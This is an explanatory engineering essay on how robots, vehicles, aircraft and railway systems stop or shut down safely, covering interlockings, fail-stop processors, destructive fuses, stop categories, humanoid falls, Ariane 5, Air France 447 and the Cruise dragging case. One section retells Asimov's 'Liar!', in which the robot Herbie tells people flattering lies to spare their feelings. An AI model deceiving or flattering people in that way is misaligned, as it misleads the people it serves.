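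NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists the changes that Uber made before it resumed testing in December 2018. The system now kept an object's past positions when its classification changed, no longer delayed emergency braking, and braked to reduce the severity of a crash even when it could not prevent one. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on. Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through the new software and reported that the software would have classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and begun braking more than 4 seconds before it. This was Uber's own simulation, and the software included other changes, so the result doesn't show how much each change contributed. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms, but only from tests at up to 25 miles per hour.

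### Winfield's robot and the hole

A robot can also have good information about everyone's position and still face two duties that it cannot both fulfil. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, tested this with small wheeled robots. Robot A had to reach a goal on the far side of an arena while avoiding a "hole", a marked square 60 centimetres wide. Robot H, which stood in for a human, could avoid obstacles but had no information about the hole and drove straight towards it.

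Every half second, robot A's software simulated about 30 possible actions 10 seconds ahead and scored each one for its danger to each robot. If the human was equally safe whatever A did, A chose an action that was safe for itself. Otherwise it chose the action that was least dangerous for the human. In a simplified version of the scenario, standing still scored 0 for A but 10 for the human, who would fall in. Moving into the human's path scored 4 for both, because a low-speed collision was likely.

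Robot A avoided the hole in every run it made alone. In every run with H, it moved into H's path, and H's obstacle avoidance then turned H away from the hole. An ordinary collision monitor could have prevented these rescues by treating standing still as safe and vetoing A's move. *An architecture for ethical robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) adds a layer that can enforce an action as well as prohibit one, so it can respond to harm that the robot would allow by doing nothing.

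For a third set of trials, the researchers added another robot, H2, which headed for the hole at the same time as H. They deliberately gave A no rule for choosing between H and H2. Over 33 runs, A saved one robot in 16, both in 3 and neither in 14, according to Winfield's own account, *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (Robohub, 2014).

Winfield found from the videos that A had time to save one robot in the runs where it saved neither. It would start towards one robot, detect the danger to the other, turn towards that one and reach neither in time. This happened because its software made a new decision every half second, and small changes in position were enough to reverse the previous one. When A did save a robot, which one it saved was often a matter of chance, because slight differences in starting time and position led it to detect one danger first.

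These trials had almost none of the usual sensing problems, because an external tracking system supplied the robots' positions and the researchers programmed the hole's location in advance. Better sensors would therefore not have stopped the dithering.

Ranking the duties would not have stopped robot A from switching between H and H2 either. One objection to using Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics is that they can conflict, and Vanderelst and Winfield reply that designers could change the ranking from case to case. A ranking can settle whether A should risk itself to save H, but it can't settle whether to save H or H2, because both had the same claim to A's help. Robot A needed a way to break the tie, even an arbitrary one, and a rule to keep to its choice unless the other option became clearly better.

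## Shutting down or destroying the control hardware on purpose

Every safety monitor described so far can veto a command or let a simpler controller drive the wheels, but it leaves the main controller running. That is reasonable when the problem is one bad command. When the controller itself may be broken, some designs cut its power, or destroy a part so that nobody can restart the machine without a repair.

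### Why the switch has to be outside the controller

Suppose a memory chip in the warehouse robot's controller has begun to corrupt stored numbers. If the engineers rely on the controller to stop the robot, it has to detect its own fault using the same bad memory. It then has to keep the motors off, although another corrupted number might switch them on. It also has to keep them off when a worker presses the start button, which requires a correct record of why it stopped.

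A device outside the controller, with its own clock and power supply, has to be able to stop the controller from moving the machine. A switch that opens and stays open is enough, unless it sticks or somebody closes it too soon. The case for destroying part of the control hardware instead depends on how likely either problem is.

| Response | What happens | What it takes to move again |
|---|---|---|
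| Pause | The controller commands zero speed | The controller changes its mind |
| Power removal | An external circuit disconnects the motors or the controller | The circuit detects healthy signals again, or someone switches the power back on |
| Lockout | The external circuit disconnects them and stays open | A person resets it |
| Blown fuse | The shutdown destroys one part in the power supply | A technician replaces the part |
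| Destroyed controller | The shutdown destroys the processor or its memory | A technician installs and calibrates a new controller |

The last three would be absurd responses to an ordinary sensor conflict. With the error rates used earlier, the camera and lidar disagree on about 3 percent of trips. A robot that made 1,000 trips a day and blew a fuse at every conflict would blow about 30 fuses a day, all with a working controller. Because a conflict is evidence about the sensors or the scene, engineers need separate evidence of a controller fault to justify disabling the controller. Railway engineers have developed several ways to get it.

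### A signal that a crashed processor is unlikely to produce

Designers often require a processor to show that it is healthy by sending a signal that keeps changing. If a steady five volts on a wire meant "healthy", a processor that crashed while holding the wire at five volts would still appear healthy. Norton and Brown (1981) patented a railway version, *Railway control signal dynamic output interlocking systems*, in which a steady signal puts equipment in its safe setting and only an alternating one can energise it.

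Guziak and Prem (1988), in *Fail safe architecture for a computer system*, US patent 4,726,024, apply the idea to the computer's own power supply. A timer regularly interrupts the processor's normal program, and the processor runs one of a series of self-checks. In one, it calculates a checksum over a block of permanent memory and compares it with the correct value. In another, it writes test patterns to a block of working memory, reads them back and restores the original contents. Others run instructions with known results. Each check begins by looking for a code value that the previous check should have left, which makes it hard for a faulty processor to skip a check.

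If the check passes, the processor resets the timer and keeps sending a square wave, an output that alternates between high and low. A separate circuit with its own clock measures the wave and accepts it only if each cycle ends within 10 percent of the prescribed time. As long as the wave is accepted, the circuit keeps turning on one or the other of two transistors, which connect the computer to its power supply. If the wave stops or its timing falls outside the 10 percent limit, both transistors turn off and the computer loses power.

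A simple watchdog timer checks only that a signal is not late. It would catch a crash but miss a processor stuck in a short loop that happens to keep switching the output, because that signal is early. The patent's filter rejects both late and early signals.

A processor that fails a self-check enters a trap, an endless loop that delays the next change in the wave. A slower timer then resets the processor, which runs all the checks again and resumes work if it passes. This stops a brief electrical disturbance from disabling the computer. After three failures within ten interrupts, the processor stays in the trap and the outside circuit cuts the power.

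The processor still tests itself here, even though the risk of self-testing was an argument for an external switch. This is tolerable because the external circuit accepts only a precisely timed wave, which a broken processor is unlikely to produce by accident. Guziak and Prem admit that the design cannot guarantee detection, and that it is less certain to detect several failures than one.

Detection also takes time. By their estimate, a round of six checks takes 7.2 milliseconds but covers only 128 bytes of each memory. Checking eight kilobytes would take 64 rounds, or nearly half a second, in which the warehouse robot could travel 70 centimetres. A processor that wrongly relies on the lidar instead of the camera will still pass all these checks, because its memory and instructions are intact.

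### Cutting power to the outputs only

An interlocking is equipment that stops a signaller from setting conflicting routes for two trains. General Railway Signal's Vital Processor Interlocking (VPI) does this with one main processor. Rutherford's *Fail-Safe Microprocessor Interlocking* explains how the VPI uses numbers to check that processor.

VPI stores a fact such as "the points are set correctly" as a long code word, with different words for true and false, because one fault could flip a single bit. It does the whole calculation in two channels that use different codes. The "true" words for inputs from the track are not kept in permanent memory. The processor obtains one by sending a test word through the input circuit, which returns the correct "true" word only if the input is energised. A stuck memory cell is therefore very unlikely to turn a false into a true.

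The processor also generates check words, each of which it can obtain only by completing a particular test. According to Reich and Bessoir (1993), in *Safety of Vital Control and Communication Systems in Guided Ground Transportation*, a report for the US government, the processor sends a main set of check words once a second to a separate board, which converts them into 20 tokens. Every 50 milliseconds, it sends a second set. With one token and one of these second sets, the board can produce 50 milliseconds of a 10-kilohertz square wave modulated at 500 hertz. Filters pass only a signal of that form, and the resulting current keeps a relay energized. All the power for the signals and points goes through that relay's contacts.

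Twenty tokens last exactly one second, so the processor has to pass the main tests again within that time to keep the relay energized. The board also destroys the check words as it uses them, so an old set can't hide a new fault.

A short circuit in an output transistor could light a green lamp even if the processor never commanded it. VPI guards against this by checking each output for current. If an output carries current when it should not, the check words are wrong and the relay drops. Reich and Bessoir put the longest delay between detecting a dangerous failure and removing the power at 140 milliseconds. In that time, a train at 100 miles per hour travels about six metres and the warehouse robot travels 21 centimetres.

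Guziak and Prem's circuit turns off the computer, while VPI's relay turns off only what the computer controls. VPI's approach seems better for most robots. If the external circuit disconnects the motors and leaves the controller running, the controller can still record what happened and sound an alarm, but it can't drive the wheels even if it is still in error.

### Disconnecting a computer that the others outvote

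VPI's reliance on one self-checking processor was typical of North America. *Microprocessors in Fail Safe Systems* (Shook, 1986) contrasts this with the European preference for several processors that check one another, and traces both approaches to each region's earlier relay systems. British Rail's Solid State Interlocking (SSI) uses the European approach. *Solid-state interlocking (SSI)* (Cribbens, 1987) presented it as an electronic replacement for electromechanical interlockings. According to Rail Engineer's *Forty years of Solid State Interlocking* (2025), SSI began controlling conventional signals at Leamington Spa in September 1985, and about 600 of these interlockings are still in service worldwide.

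Three processors in SSI run identical software, and each compares the outputs of all three. The system disconnects a module when the other two outvote it, and keeps working as long as those two agree (Morley, 1996, *Safety Assurance in Interlocking Design*).

*Combining replicated sub-system outputs* (Brown, 1983), a patent application from the signalling company Westinghouse, describes how relays can disconnect a faulty computer in a similar three-computer interlocking. Each computer has a checking circuit that compares all three outputs and indicates whether each one agrees with the majority, which gives nine results in total. The relays combine these results and keep a computer's power on only if all three circuits indicate that it agrees with the majority. A faulty computer therefore cannot stay on just because its own checking circuit passes it.

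Under this rule, any one checker can also cut the power to a healthy computer. If a broken checker rejected all three outputs, the relays would shut down the whole interlocking. That risk is reasonable on a railway, where the trains would stop, but it would not be in an aircraft.

Brown's relays suspend the faulty computer without damaging it until someone deals with it. In SSI, a technician replaces the failed module, and the two working modules bring the new one up to date before it joins them. If two modules fail, the whole interlocking locks out. According to *Solid State Interlocking (SSI)* (2005), a maintenance standard from the Australian Rail Track Corporation (ARTC), all signals turn red and stay red until staff install working modules. A technician then restarts the system from a terminal, waits out a four-minute delay, and enables the interlocking by hand.

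Before enabling the interlocking again, the technician has to re-enter, from a written log, every restriction that was in force when it failed. Some of these may have closed a route because people were working on the track. If the technician resets the interlocking quickly and skips this step, it could let a train into that route even though its hardware is working correctly. Replacing or destroying the hardware would not prevent this mistake.

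Morley describes three ways SSI can restart after an interruption, depending on how much of its memory has survived. After a complete loss of power, SSI starts in a safe configuration and waits for a technician. If the power was off only briefly, it may keep its restrictions, wait long enough for every train to stop, and then restart by itself. If the record of routes can also be kept, it restarts at once.

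Shutting down has different effects on different devices on the track. According to ARTC's standard, a signal goes to red when its control module fails completely, but points stay locked in their last position. This makes sense because points that moved to a fixed "safe" position could derail a train crossing them. A robot's designer similarly has to choose a safe state for each motor, since a wheel and a gripper may have different ones.

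### Fail-stop processors

*Fail-Stop Processors* (1983), by Richard Schlichting and Fred Schneider, gave this kind of shutdown an exact definition. It described an ideal processor that halts when it fails instead of making a wrong change that others could see. Other processors can tell that it has halted. Its working memory is lost, but they can still read anything it wrote to stable storage. A fail-silent unit also produces no wrong output, but it doesn't have to leave a record that others can use.

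No finite amount of hardware can make a perfect fail-stop processor, because enough simultaneous faults will defeat any checking circuit. The practical version is a k-fail-stop processor, which behaves like a perfect one as long as no more than k of its components fail. In a design Schneider published in 1984, k + 1 processors run the same program, and 2k + 1 storage units compare the requests they receive. If the requests differ, the working storage units treat the whole assembly as failed and accept no more changes.

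Building control hardware that halts after one fault takes two processors and three storage units. Two processors are enough because the system halts when they disagree, but the storage needs three units because it has to survive the fault.

People who want a robot to "die" when it fails sometimes use Schlichting and Schneider's fail-stop processor as a model. That processor is designed both to halt when it fails and to preserve its stable storage. A replacement robot could read from the storage that the first robot had been carrying a pallet towards bay six and had detected a person in the aisle. A charge that burned the controller and its storage would stop the robot, but it would also destroy the information that makes a fail-stop processor useful.

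### Parts that are meant to break

Some machines contain parts that a shutdown destroys. Many electric cars have a pyrotechnic fuse in the cable from the high-voltage battery. When the car's electronics detect a serious crash, they ignite a small explosive charge, which drives a piston or blade through a copper conductor within a few milliseconds. The car also has contactors, large switches that can disconnect the battery reversibly, but a very high current can weld their contacts together and prevent them from opening.

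The pyrotechnic fuse normally needs an electrical pulse to fire, so a broken wire leaves the battery connected, much as in Hadaway's power-saving signal circuit. Designers can reduce this risk by having the electronics regularly check that the wire is intact, using a current too small to fire the igniter.

The table-saw maker SawStop uses a destructive brake because an ordinary one would be too slow. The saw puts a small electrical signal on the blade, and a finger touching the blade changes that signal. A spring then pushes a block of aluminium into the spinning teeth, which stops the blade in about five milliseconds. This uses up the brake cartridge and usually ruins the blade. Very wet wood or a piece of metal can also trigger the brake, but losing a blade is much less serious than losing a finger.

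In both machines, the designers destroy a cheap part between the energy source and the hazard rather than the controller. Once a robot's motors have no power, there seems to be little reason to burn its processor unless the processor could do harm in some other way, such as by sending commands to other robots. Even then, cutting the network connection would be the more obvious remedy.

### Asimov's "Liar!"

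The best-known controller that destroys itself belongs to Herbie, a fictional robot in Isaac Asimov's short story "Liar!" (1941). A manufacturing accident gave Herbie the ability to read minds. Asimov's First Law of Robotics forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. Because Herbie can detect hurt feelings, it counts them as harm and tells people whatever they want to hear.

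One of these lies humiliates Susan Calvin, the company's robot psychologist, and she confronts Herbie with a dilemma. Two of her colleagues want to know what went wrong when the company built it. Telling them will hurt their pride, because a machine will have solved a problem that they couldn't, but withholding the answer will hurt them too. Calvin repeats both halves of the dilemma until Herbie collapses, and its brain never recovers.

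In *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, published in two parts in 1993 and 1994, the Australian information systems specialist Roger Clarke treated the robot stories as thought experiments in system design. He concluded that the stories undermine their own premise, because a set of rules cannot reliably constrain a robot's behaviour. On this reading, Herbie is deadlocked because every available action, including silence, breaks the same rule, and he has no way to choose the least bad one. Winfield's robot A had a milder version of the problem when it dithered between two robots headed for a hole, but it could still run the next day.

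Nobody in the story designed Herbie to break down as a safeguard when its duties conflicted. The breakdown comes after its lies have done their damage, and is triggered by a cruel question rather than a fault in the brain. A designer who expected such conflicts would have provided a default, such as refusing to answer and calling a supervisor, and ranked it above sparing people's feelings.

Two of the story's details are still good engineering warnings. The explanation of what went wrong in manufacture is lost with Herbie's brain, and Calvin triggers the breakdown on purpose, using only words.

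### Ariane 5 and the unit that shut itself down

The first Ariane 5, a European rocket, took off from French Guiana on 4 June 1996 with four scientific satellites on board. Two inertial reference units with identical hardware and software measured its orientation and movement. One was active and the other ran as a spare.

About 30 seconds after lift-off, the software in each unit tried to convert a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, but the number exceeded 32,767, the largest value that format can hold. The software dated from Ariane 4, which gained horizontal velocity much more slowly, and its engineers had left this particular conversion unprotected. The specification required a unit to report any such error, save the details in memory and shut down its processor. The spare unit shut down first, and the active unit followed less than a tenth of a second later.

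The inquiry board, chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions, found that the failed active unit had then sent a diagnostic pattern to the main computer, which processed it as flight data. The computer swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened. The launcher turned sharply, and aerodynamic forces began to tear it apart.

The units had shut down because of an error in a calculation that served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off. The calculation was part of a function that aligned the units before launch. If the software had ignored the error, or substituted the largest number that would fit, the units could probably have kept guiding the rocket. The board blamed a habit in the Ariane programme of considering only random hardware failures. Shutting down a faulty unit and switching to the spare is sensible when the failure is random, but it removes both units when they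 share a design error. The board recommended that no sensor should stop sending its best available data.

That recommendation goes a little too far as a general rule for robots, since a sensor that keeps sending bad data can mislead a controller that has no other way to detect the fault. But it does show that a shutdown rule has to assume a healthy alternative exists. The flight also exposed a simpler error. The active unit stopped navigating but kept transmitting, so it was neither fail-silent nor fail-stop.

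A second shutdown system on the same rocket, its self-destruct charges, worked as designed. The charges went off when the boosters began to tear away from the main stage. The rocket could not stop safely or return to the ground, and breaking it up in the air was better than letting it fall in one piece with its fuel.

Investigators recovered both inertial units from the wreckage. The active unit's memory was especially useful because it held details of the failure that the launcher had not transmitted to the ground. If the shutdown rule had also required destroying that memory, the flight would have ended the same way, but the board would have had less evidence of what went wrong.

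### What a destructive shutdown costs

If a shutdown circuit trips spuriously once in 100,000 hours, a single robot running day and night would have one false trip in about 11 years. A fleet of 1,000 robots that each work 4,000 hours a year accumulates four million hours, so it would have 40 false trips a year. Staff would have to inspect and reset 40 robots if the circuit triggered a lockout, while a destructive shutdown would lose the owner 40 healthy controllers.

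False trips come from ordinary causes. Morley notes that SSI's trackside modules treat an overlong gap between messages as a broken link and set their equipment to the safe state, even if the software has only run late. Reliabilityweb's *Why a Single Safety Controller Failure Triggered a Gas Turbine Trip* reports that a turbine shut down when one of its three safety controllers failed, despite two-out-of-three voting.

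Whether 40 controllers a year is too many depends on what destroying them achieves. Let f be the number of genuine controller faults that trip the circuit each year, and s the number of spurious trips. Let C be the extra cost of destroying a controller instead of locking it out, and L the loss if a faulty controller injures someone. Finally, let r be the reduction in the chance of such an injury, per genuine fault, that destruction achieves compared with a lockout. Destruction is worthwhile if

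f × r × L > (f + s) × C

Suppose the fleet has 2 genuine faults a year along with its 40 spurious trips, staff wrongly return 1 in 20 locked-out faulty controllers to service, and 1 in 5 of those then injures someone. Then r is 0.01, and L must exceed 2,100 times C. If a new controller and the extra downtime cost $5,000, destroying the controller is worthwhile only if the injury counts as a loss of more than $10.5 million. A death might count as a loss that large, so destruction could still be justified.

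The case for destruction is much weaker if the alternative is a better lockout. Suppose the owner requires staff to replace and test the controller before a restart, as railways do with SSI modules, and this reduces wrong restarts from one in 20 to one in 200. Destruction would then have to prevent a loss of more than $105 million to be worth the same cost. The replacement rule also costs money, but the manufacturer can repair the removed controllers. Most of the benefit of destruction comes from keeping the suspect unit out of service, and a strict replacement rule provides nearly all of that benefit.

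Being able to repair units easily matters when many are in use. Rail Engineer reports that SSI equipment averages about 10 years between failures and that more than 50,000 trackside modules are in use. If that average applies to each module, about 5,000 fail every year, and staff replace each one by unplugging it and plugging in another.

The calculation is also based on false trips happening one at a time. A mistake in a software update could make all 1,000 robots fail the same self-check at once. The warehouse would lose a day or two with lockouts while engineers corrected the update, but destructive shutdowns would cost it the whole fleet, and probably the supplier's spares too if anyone installed the faulty software on them.

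Evidence is easy to lose even without an explosion. Under the ARTC standard, staff must not use the tester for SSI's trackside modules on any module involved in a suspected signalling irregularity, because the tester erases the module's memory. The maintainer also has to keep everyone away from the computer that logs the system's messages until an engineer arrives. A robot with a destructive shutdown would need a similar log, stored well away from the part that breaks.

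A robot with a destroyed controller also can't help anyone. If it is blocking a fire exit, it can't move aside, and if its gripper is holding someone's sleeve, it may not be able to let go. A person needs a mechanical way to release the brakes and the gripper. Some robots also fall over when they lose power, so the shutdown itself could injure someone.

An attacker who can trigger a destructive shutdown can put a robot out of action without ever taking control of it, whereas tricking it into pausing only delays it by a few seconds each time. Sensor conflicts are a particularly bad trigger because an outsider can create them by changing what the sensors detect. The trigger should depend on evidence from inside the machine, ideally two independent signs of a fault. Requiring both signs has the usual drawback of a 2oo2 vote, but that matters less if an ordinary lockout still acts on either sign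 alone.

### When destruction beats a lockout

Destroying a part is better only when a reversible shutdown would not work. The shutdown may be too slow, as an ordinary brake on a table saw would be, or its contacts may weld together, as in the car. People may also be so likely to override a lockout, with such severe results, that only a missing part will keep the machine off. This last reason needs evidence from actual use, because a technician willing to bypass a lockout may also be willing to bridge a blown fuse with wire.

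The machine must be safe without the part that is shut down or destroyed, and must stay safe until a repair crew arrives. Nobody should depend on the machine in the meantime. The trigger must be specific enough that the owner can tolerate false trips across the whole fleet, even if every robot trips at once. The part should be the smallest one whose loss removes the hazard, and records should be stored outside it.

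The warehouse robot's controller fails the first of these tests. The robot moves at walking pace, so a relay in the motor supply is fast enough. The relay drops out when the controller stops producing the right signal and stays out until someone resets it with a key. Engineers worried that the relay will weld shut can put a second one in series and test both at every start. The robot's battery is a better candidate. If a falling pallet crushes the robot and the battery cable shorts against the frame, the current may be high enough to weld both relays shut, and nobody will want the battery reconnected before a technician has examined it. A fuse in the cable would be worth destroying, and the controller could stay on a small separate supply to report the robot's location.

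## When stopping is itself dangerous

A relay in the motor supply is a good way to stop the warehouse robot because it can stand in an aisle without power and do little harm. Many machines have no such resting state. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that an immediate stop can be hazardous when a robot is balancing, bearing a load or in physical contact with someone, so no single response is safe for every robot.

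### What remains when the power is off

Cutting the power stops more energy from entering a machine but doesn't remove the energy already in it. Suppose the warehouse robot's only brakes are its motors, and they lose power while it is moving at 1.5 metres per second. If rolling resistance slows it by 0.2 metres per second squared, it coasts for 5.6 metres, compared with 75 centimetres under powered braking. Cutting the power would make the robot more likely to hit the person ahead. The usual remedy is a spring-applied brake that closes when the current fails.

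Raised weights, compressed air and charged capacitors also store energy. An air cylinder can stay under pressure for hours after a shutdown and then move when a technician loosens a hose. When a crane or robot arm loses power, only a brake or a valve keeps its load from falling.

The same brake can hurt someone the machine has trapped. If a robot arm pins a person's hand against a table and the power goes off, the brakes lock and the arm keeps pressing. Moving the arm away takes either power or a brake that a colleague can release by hand.

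A stationary machine can also be in other people's way. Signals protect a stopped train from the one behind it, but a car that stops in a motorway lane depends on other drivers noticing it in time.

### Stop categories 0, 1 and 2

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop by what happens to the power. A category 0 stop removes power from the motors and other actuators immediately. In a category 1 stop, the machine keeps its power while it slows down under control, and loses it once it has stopped. A category 2 stop is also controlled, but the power stays on afterwards. The numbers do not rank the stops by safety, although the standard requires an emergency stop to be category 0 or 1.

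The table applies each category to a robot arm that is carrying a 30-kilogram part above a workbench.

| Category | What the arm does | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The motors go dead and the brakes close | The arm sags before the brakes hold, and the gripper may drop the part |
| 1 | The arm slows under control, then the brakes close and the power goes off | A faulty controller may move the arm the wrong way before the power goes off |
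| 2 | The arm slows and its motors hold the part still | A fault may start the arm moving again |

If the brakes take a tenth of a second to close after a category 0 stop, a part in free fall would drop about five centimetres in that time. The gripper may matter more, because a vacuum gripper loses suction when its pump stops, unless it has a reserve. A spring-closed gripper keeps its grip without power.

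In a category 1 stop, the arm could put the part down before the power goes off. This depends on a working controller, so designers often add a separate timer that cuts the power after a fixed delay. The delay has to be long enough for a normal stop, but a faulty controller could keep moving the arm dangerously until it ends. With a delay of 0.8 seconds, an arm moving at 2 metres per second could travel another 1.6 metres.

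A category 2 stop suits a brief pause, because the arm can resume at once. If somebody is going to reach under the part, a separate monitor should check that the arm stays still and cut the power if it moves. Cutting the power turns the stop into category 0 while the part is still in the air, so the brakes and gripper must be able to hold the part without power.

Category 1 or 2 seems the better choice for an ordinary sensor conflict with no sign of a controller fault. Category 0 makes more sense when the motor drives or the controller may be broken, because a controlled stop relies on them.

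### When a humanoid loses power

A humanoid robot stays upright because its controller corrects its balance many times a second. *Beyond the Collision*, a safety supplier's article in Machine Design, contrasts humanoids with fixed arms, which engineers can usually make safe by cutting the power. It warns that a category 0 stop, which cuts power immediately, could create a greater danger on a walking humanoid than the one that prompted the stop.

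Suppose a humanoid is 1.7 metres tall, weighs 65 kilograms and is leaning five degrees forward when it loses power. If its joints stayed stiff, it would fall like a pole, and its head would hit the floor after about 1.2 seconds at around 7 metres per second. The fall would release about 540 joules, as much as a 10-kilogram weight dropped from 5.5 metres. If the joints went limp, the robot would fold at the knees and hips, and its landing point would be harder to predict.

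Brakes that lock every joint would turn the robot into a statue, which stays up only if its weight is over its feet and it is barely moving. A walking robot has to deal with its momentum first. In the simplest model of walking, the robot can come to rest only if it puts a foot at a distance

x = v √(h/g)

ahead of its centre of mass, where v is its speed, h is the height of its centre of mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 1 metre per second, with h at 0.9 metres, x is about 30 centimetres. That is further than the front foot usually reaches at that moment, so the robot needs at least one more powered step.

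A robot can also lower itself with its joints resisting the movement. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop and Recovery Procedures* describes a legged robot whose emergency button puts every joint into high damping. The legs then resist movement but do not respond to position commands, and the robot may settle to the ground under gravity. A different button, in the robot's app, cuts power to all the motors. Rainbow Robotics warns that this does not lock the legs, so the robot can slide or roll on a slope. Someone who has used only one of these buttons could be surprised by what the other does. Damping helps a tall two-legged robot less, because the robot may still topple, though more slowly.

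Controlled kneeling is a better option when the robot has time for it. If kneeling lowers the centre of mass from 0.9 to 0.5 metres, any later fall releases about 44 percent less energy. But the robot needs a second or two of power, a reasonable estimate of its own balance, and an empty patch of floor so that it doesn't kneel on someone, such as a child. If there is an overhead tether or a rail, the robot could instead make a supported stop by letting the tether take its weight or holding the rail before its motors switch off.

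Carrying a load makes stopping safely more complicated. A 15-kilogram box held 40 centimetres in front of a 65-kilogram robot moves their combined centre of mass forward by 7.5 centimetres. If the robot drops the box, the centre of mass suddenly shifts back by that distance, and the controller has to correct for it at once. If there is time, the robot should put the box down before it kneels.

Agility Robotics, an American company that makes the humanoid robot Digit, learned partly from falls that stopping can be dangerous. The company's *Built for the Real World* says that Digit at first had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but Digit would fall if it had trouble communicating with that controller. The designers had treated loss of contact as a reason to stop, as railways do, but the robot could not stop safely without help.

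Agility Robotics later moved the safety controller on board and added a category 1 stop, which also acts when communication fails. The company says this stop keeps power to the actuators while the robot slows, then removes it. According to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, the power stays on until the robot can stop without falling over. Despite these changes, the Digit robots already deployed still operate behind physical barriers. The company hopes that the fifth generation will be able to share a space with people at a safe distance.

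Barriers are the most convincing of these measures so far, because they work even if the battery cable breaks and the robot cannot kneel. They also protect people when the robot's balance sensors conflict, for example when the tilt sensor and the leg-joint sensors give conflicting readings of whether the robot is leaning. Cutting the power then would make a possible fall certain. It would usually be better for the robot to kneel before its estimate of its tilt gets worse.

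### The draft standard for balancing robots

Existing safety standards leave a gap here. In the proposal for a new standard, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) explained that its standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots. Its standard for industrial robots doesn't address the risks of moving around, and its standard for service robots doesn't cover industrial sites.

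The new standard, ISO 25785-1, will cover industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", ISO's term for robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. The definition includes two-legged, four-legged and wheeled balancing robots. It sensibly depends on how a robot stays up rather than whether it looks human.

ISO had a working draft of ISO 25785-1 by June 2025. By June 2026 the project had reached stage 30.20, at which a committee draft goes out to members for comment. The standard still needs a public draft and a final vote. DIN, Germany's standards body, lists a parallel European project that began in January 2026.

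More than 120 experts from 17 countries were working on an ISO safety standard for humanoid robots, according to ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026). Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American automation trade association A3, named falls after a loss of power as one of the new hazards the standard has to address. She gave May 2028 as the target for publication. Novanta, a supplier involved in the work, also describes a three-year schedule starting in July 2025. Companies that sell humanoids before the standard is published have to justify their own choice of safe state without a published standard for these machines.

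Once published, the standard will not cover humanoids in homes or shops, because it applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It also leaves out robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control, and inherently dangerous loads such as molten metal. ISO plans to develop a separate second part on how companies install these robots for particular jobs.

### Air France 447 and the handover to the crew

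An airliner at cruising altitude cannot stop, so its designers must choose another response to conflicting sensor data. On Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009, that response was to hand control to the pilots.

The A330 calculates its airspeed from two air pressures, one of which it measures with forward-facing tubes called pitot probes. According to the BEA, the aircraft had three probes feeding three separate computers, and each probe was electrically heated to keep ice out. The autopilot's computers rejected any one source that deviated too far from the other two, so they could keep working after a single failure but needed at least two valid sources. On flight 447, ice crystals probably blocked the probes, although the investigation found no malfunction in the computers that controlled the heating. The airspeeds became inconsistent,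 and the autopilot disconnected.

This was the intended behaviour. Flight Safety Foundation notes that the flight controls also switched to a mode with fewer protections against leaving the aircraft's safe range of speeds and attitudes. The automatic thrust control disconnected too. When this happens, the A330 holds the engines at their last setting and alerts the pilots with a flashing message and a chime every five seconds until one of them takes over.

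The designers had assumed that the aircraft would be safe with a trained crew who knew that the airspeeds were unreliable. Both parts of that assumption failed. The captain had left the cockpit before the trouble began, and the two co-pilots did not call for the unreliable-airspeed procedure, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. The pilot flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft left its safe flight envelope less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected. It stalled and fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board.

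AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) reports that the investigators cited both the inconsistent airspeeds and the "inappropriate control inputs". In FlightGlobal, the investigators attribute the excessive inputs to startle and emotional shock, made worse by a lack of training in high-altitude handling. AVweb's claim that the pilots had no training in flying with questionable airspeeds seems too strong, because the BEA's training records show that both co-pilots had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed within the previous six months. They did lack practice in flying by hand at high altitude.

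The aircraft also gave the crew unreliable stall warnings. Its computers treated the angle-of-attack data as invalid when the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, so the warning stopped while the aircraft was still stalled. It sounded again when the pilot lowered the nose and the speed rose. A missing warning could mean either that the aircraft was flying normally or that its computers had rejected the data.

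The flight director, a pair of bars on the display that show which way to steer, could also return too early. It vanished when the airspeed readings conflicted but came back automatically as soon as two of them agreed again. Two blocked probes can give matching wrong readings, and a pilot might reasonably take the returning bars as a sign that the problem was over.

Handing control to the crew was a defensible design, since other Airbus crews had lost airspeed in the same way and kept control. But a handover to a person is a safe state only if the person can take over in the time available. The aircraft still had reliable attitude measurements from its inertial sensors, and for a short time it could have held its existing pitch and thrust without airspeed data. An automatic mode that did this would have given the crew time to work out what had failed.

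### The Cruise car that pulled over

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car in the next lane. The driverless car, operated by the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, hit her and stopped, then moved again with her underneath it, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) before its final stop. These details come from an account by the law firm Quinn Emanuel that Cruise (2024) gave to California's utilities regulator.

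Fortune (2024) reports that the car detected the person and stopped, but classified the crash as a side impact and began to pull over. Pulling over is a common minimal risk condition for a driverless car because it reduces the chance that another vehicle will hit it. The designers had assumed that a car is safer at the roadside than stopped in a lane. That assumption is usually right after another vehicle scrapes the car's side, but it was disastrously wrong with a person pinned underneath.

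Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that Exponent, an engineering consultancy, found that the car failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of it had hit her, and was wrong about its own position. Without these errors, it would have made an emergency stop instead of continuing. Cameras and lidars on a car's roof and sides have trouble seeing underneath it, so a clear view of the surrounding street was poor evidence that nobody was under the car.

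Staying put was the better choice even if the car's classification was uncertain. Suppose there was only a 1 percent chance that someone was under the car, and that dragging them would be 1,000 times as bad as blocking the lane. The expected harm from moving would then be ten times the harm from waiting. These numbers understate the case for waiting, since the car had just hit a person. A human driver would get out and look, and a driverless car can have remote staff check its cameras or send someone before it moves.

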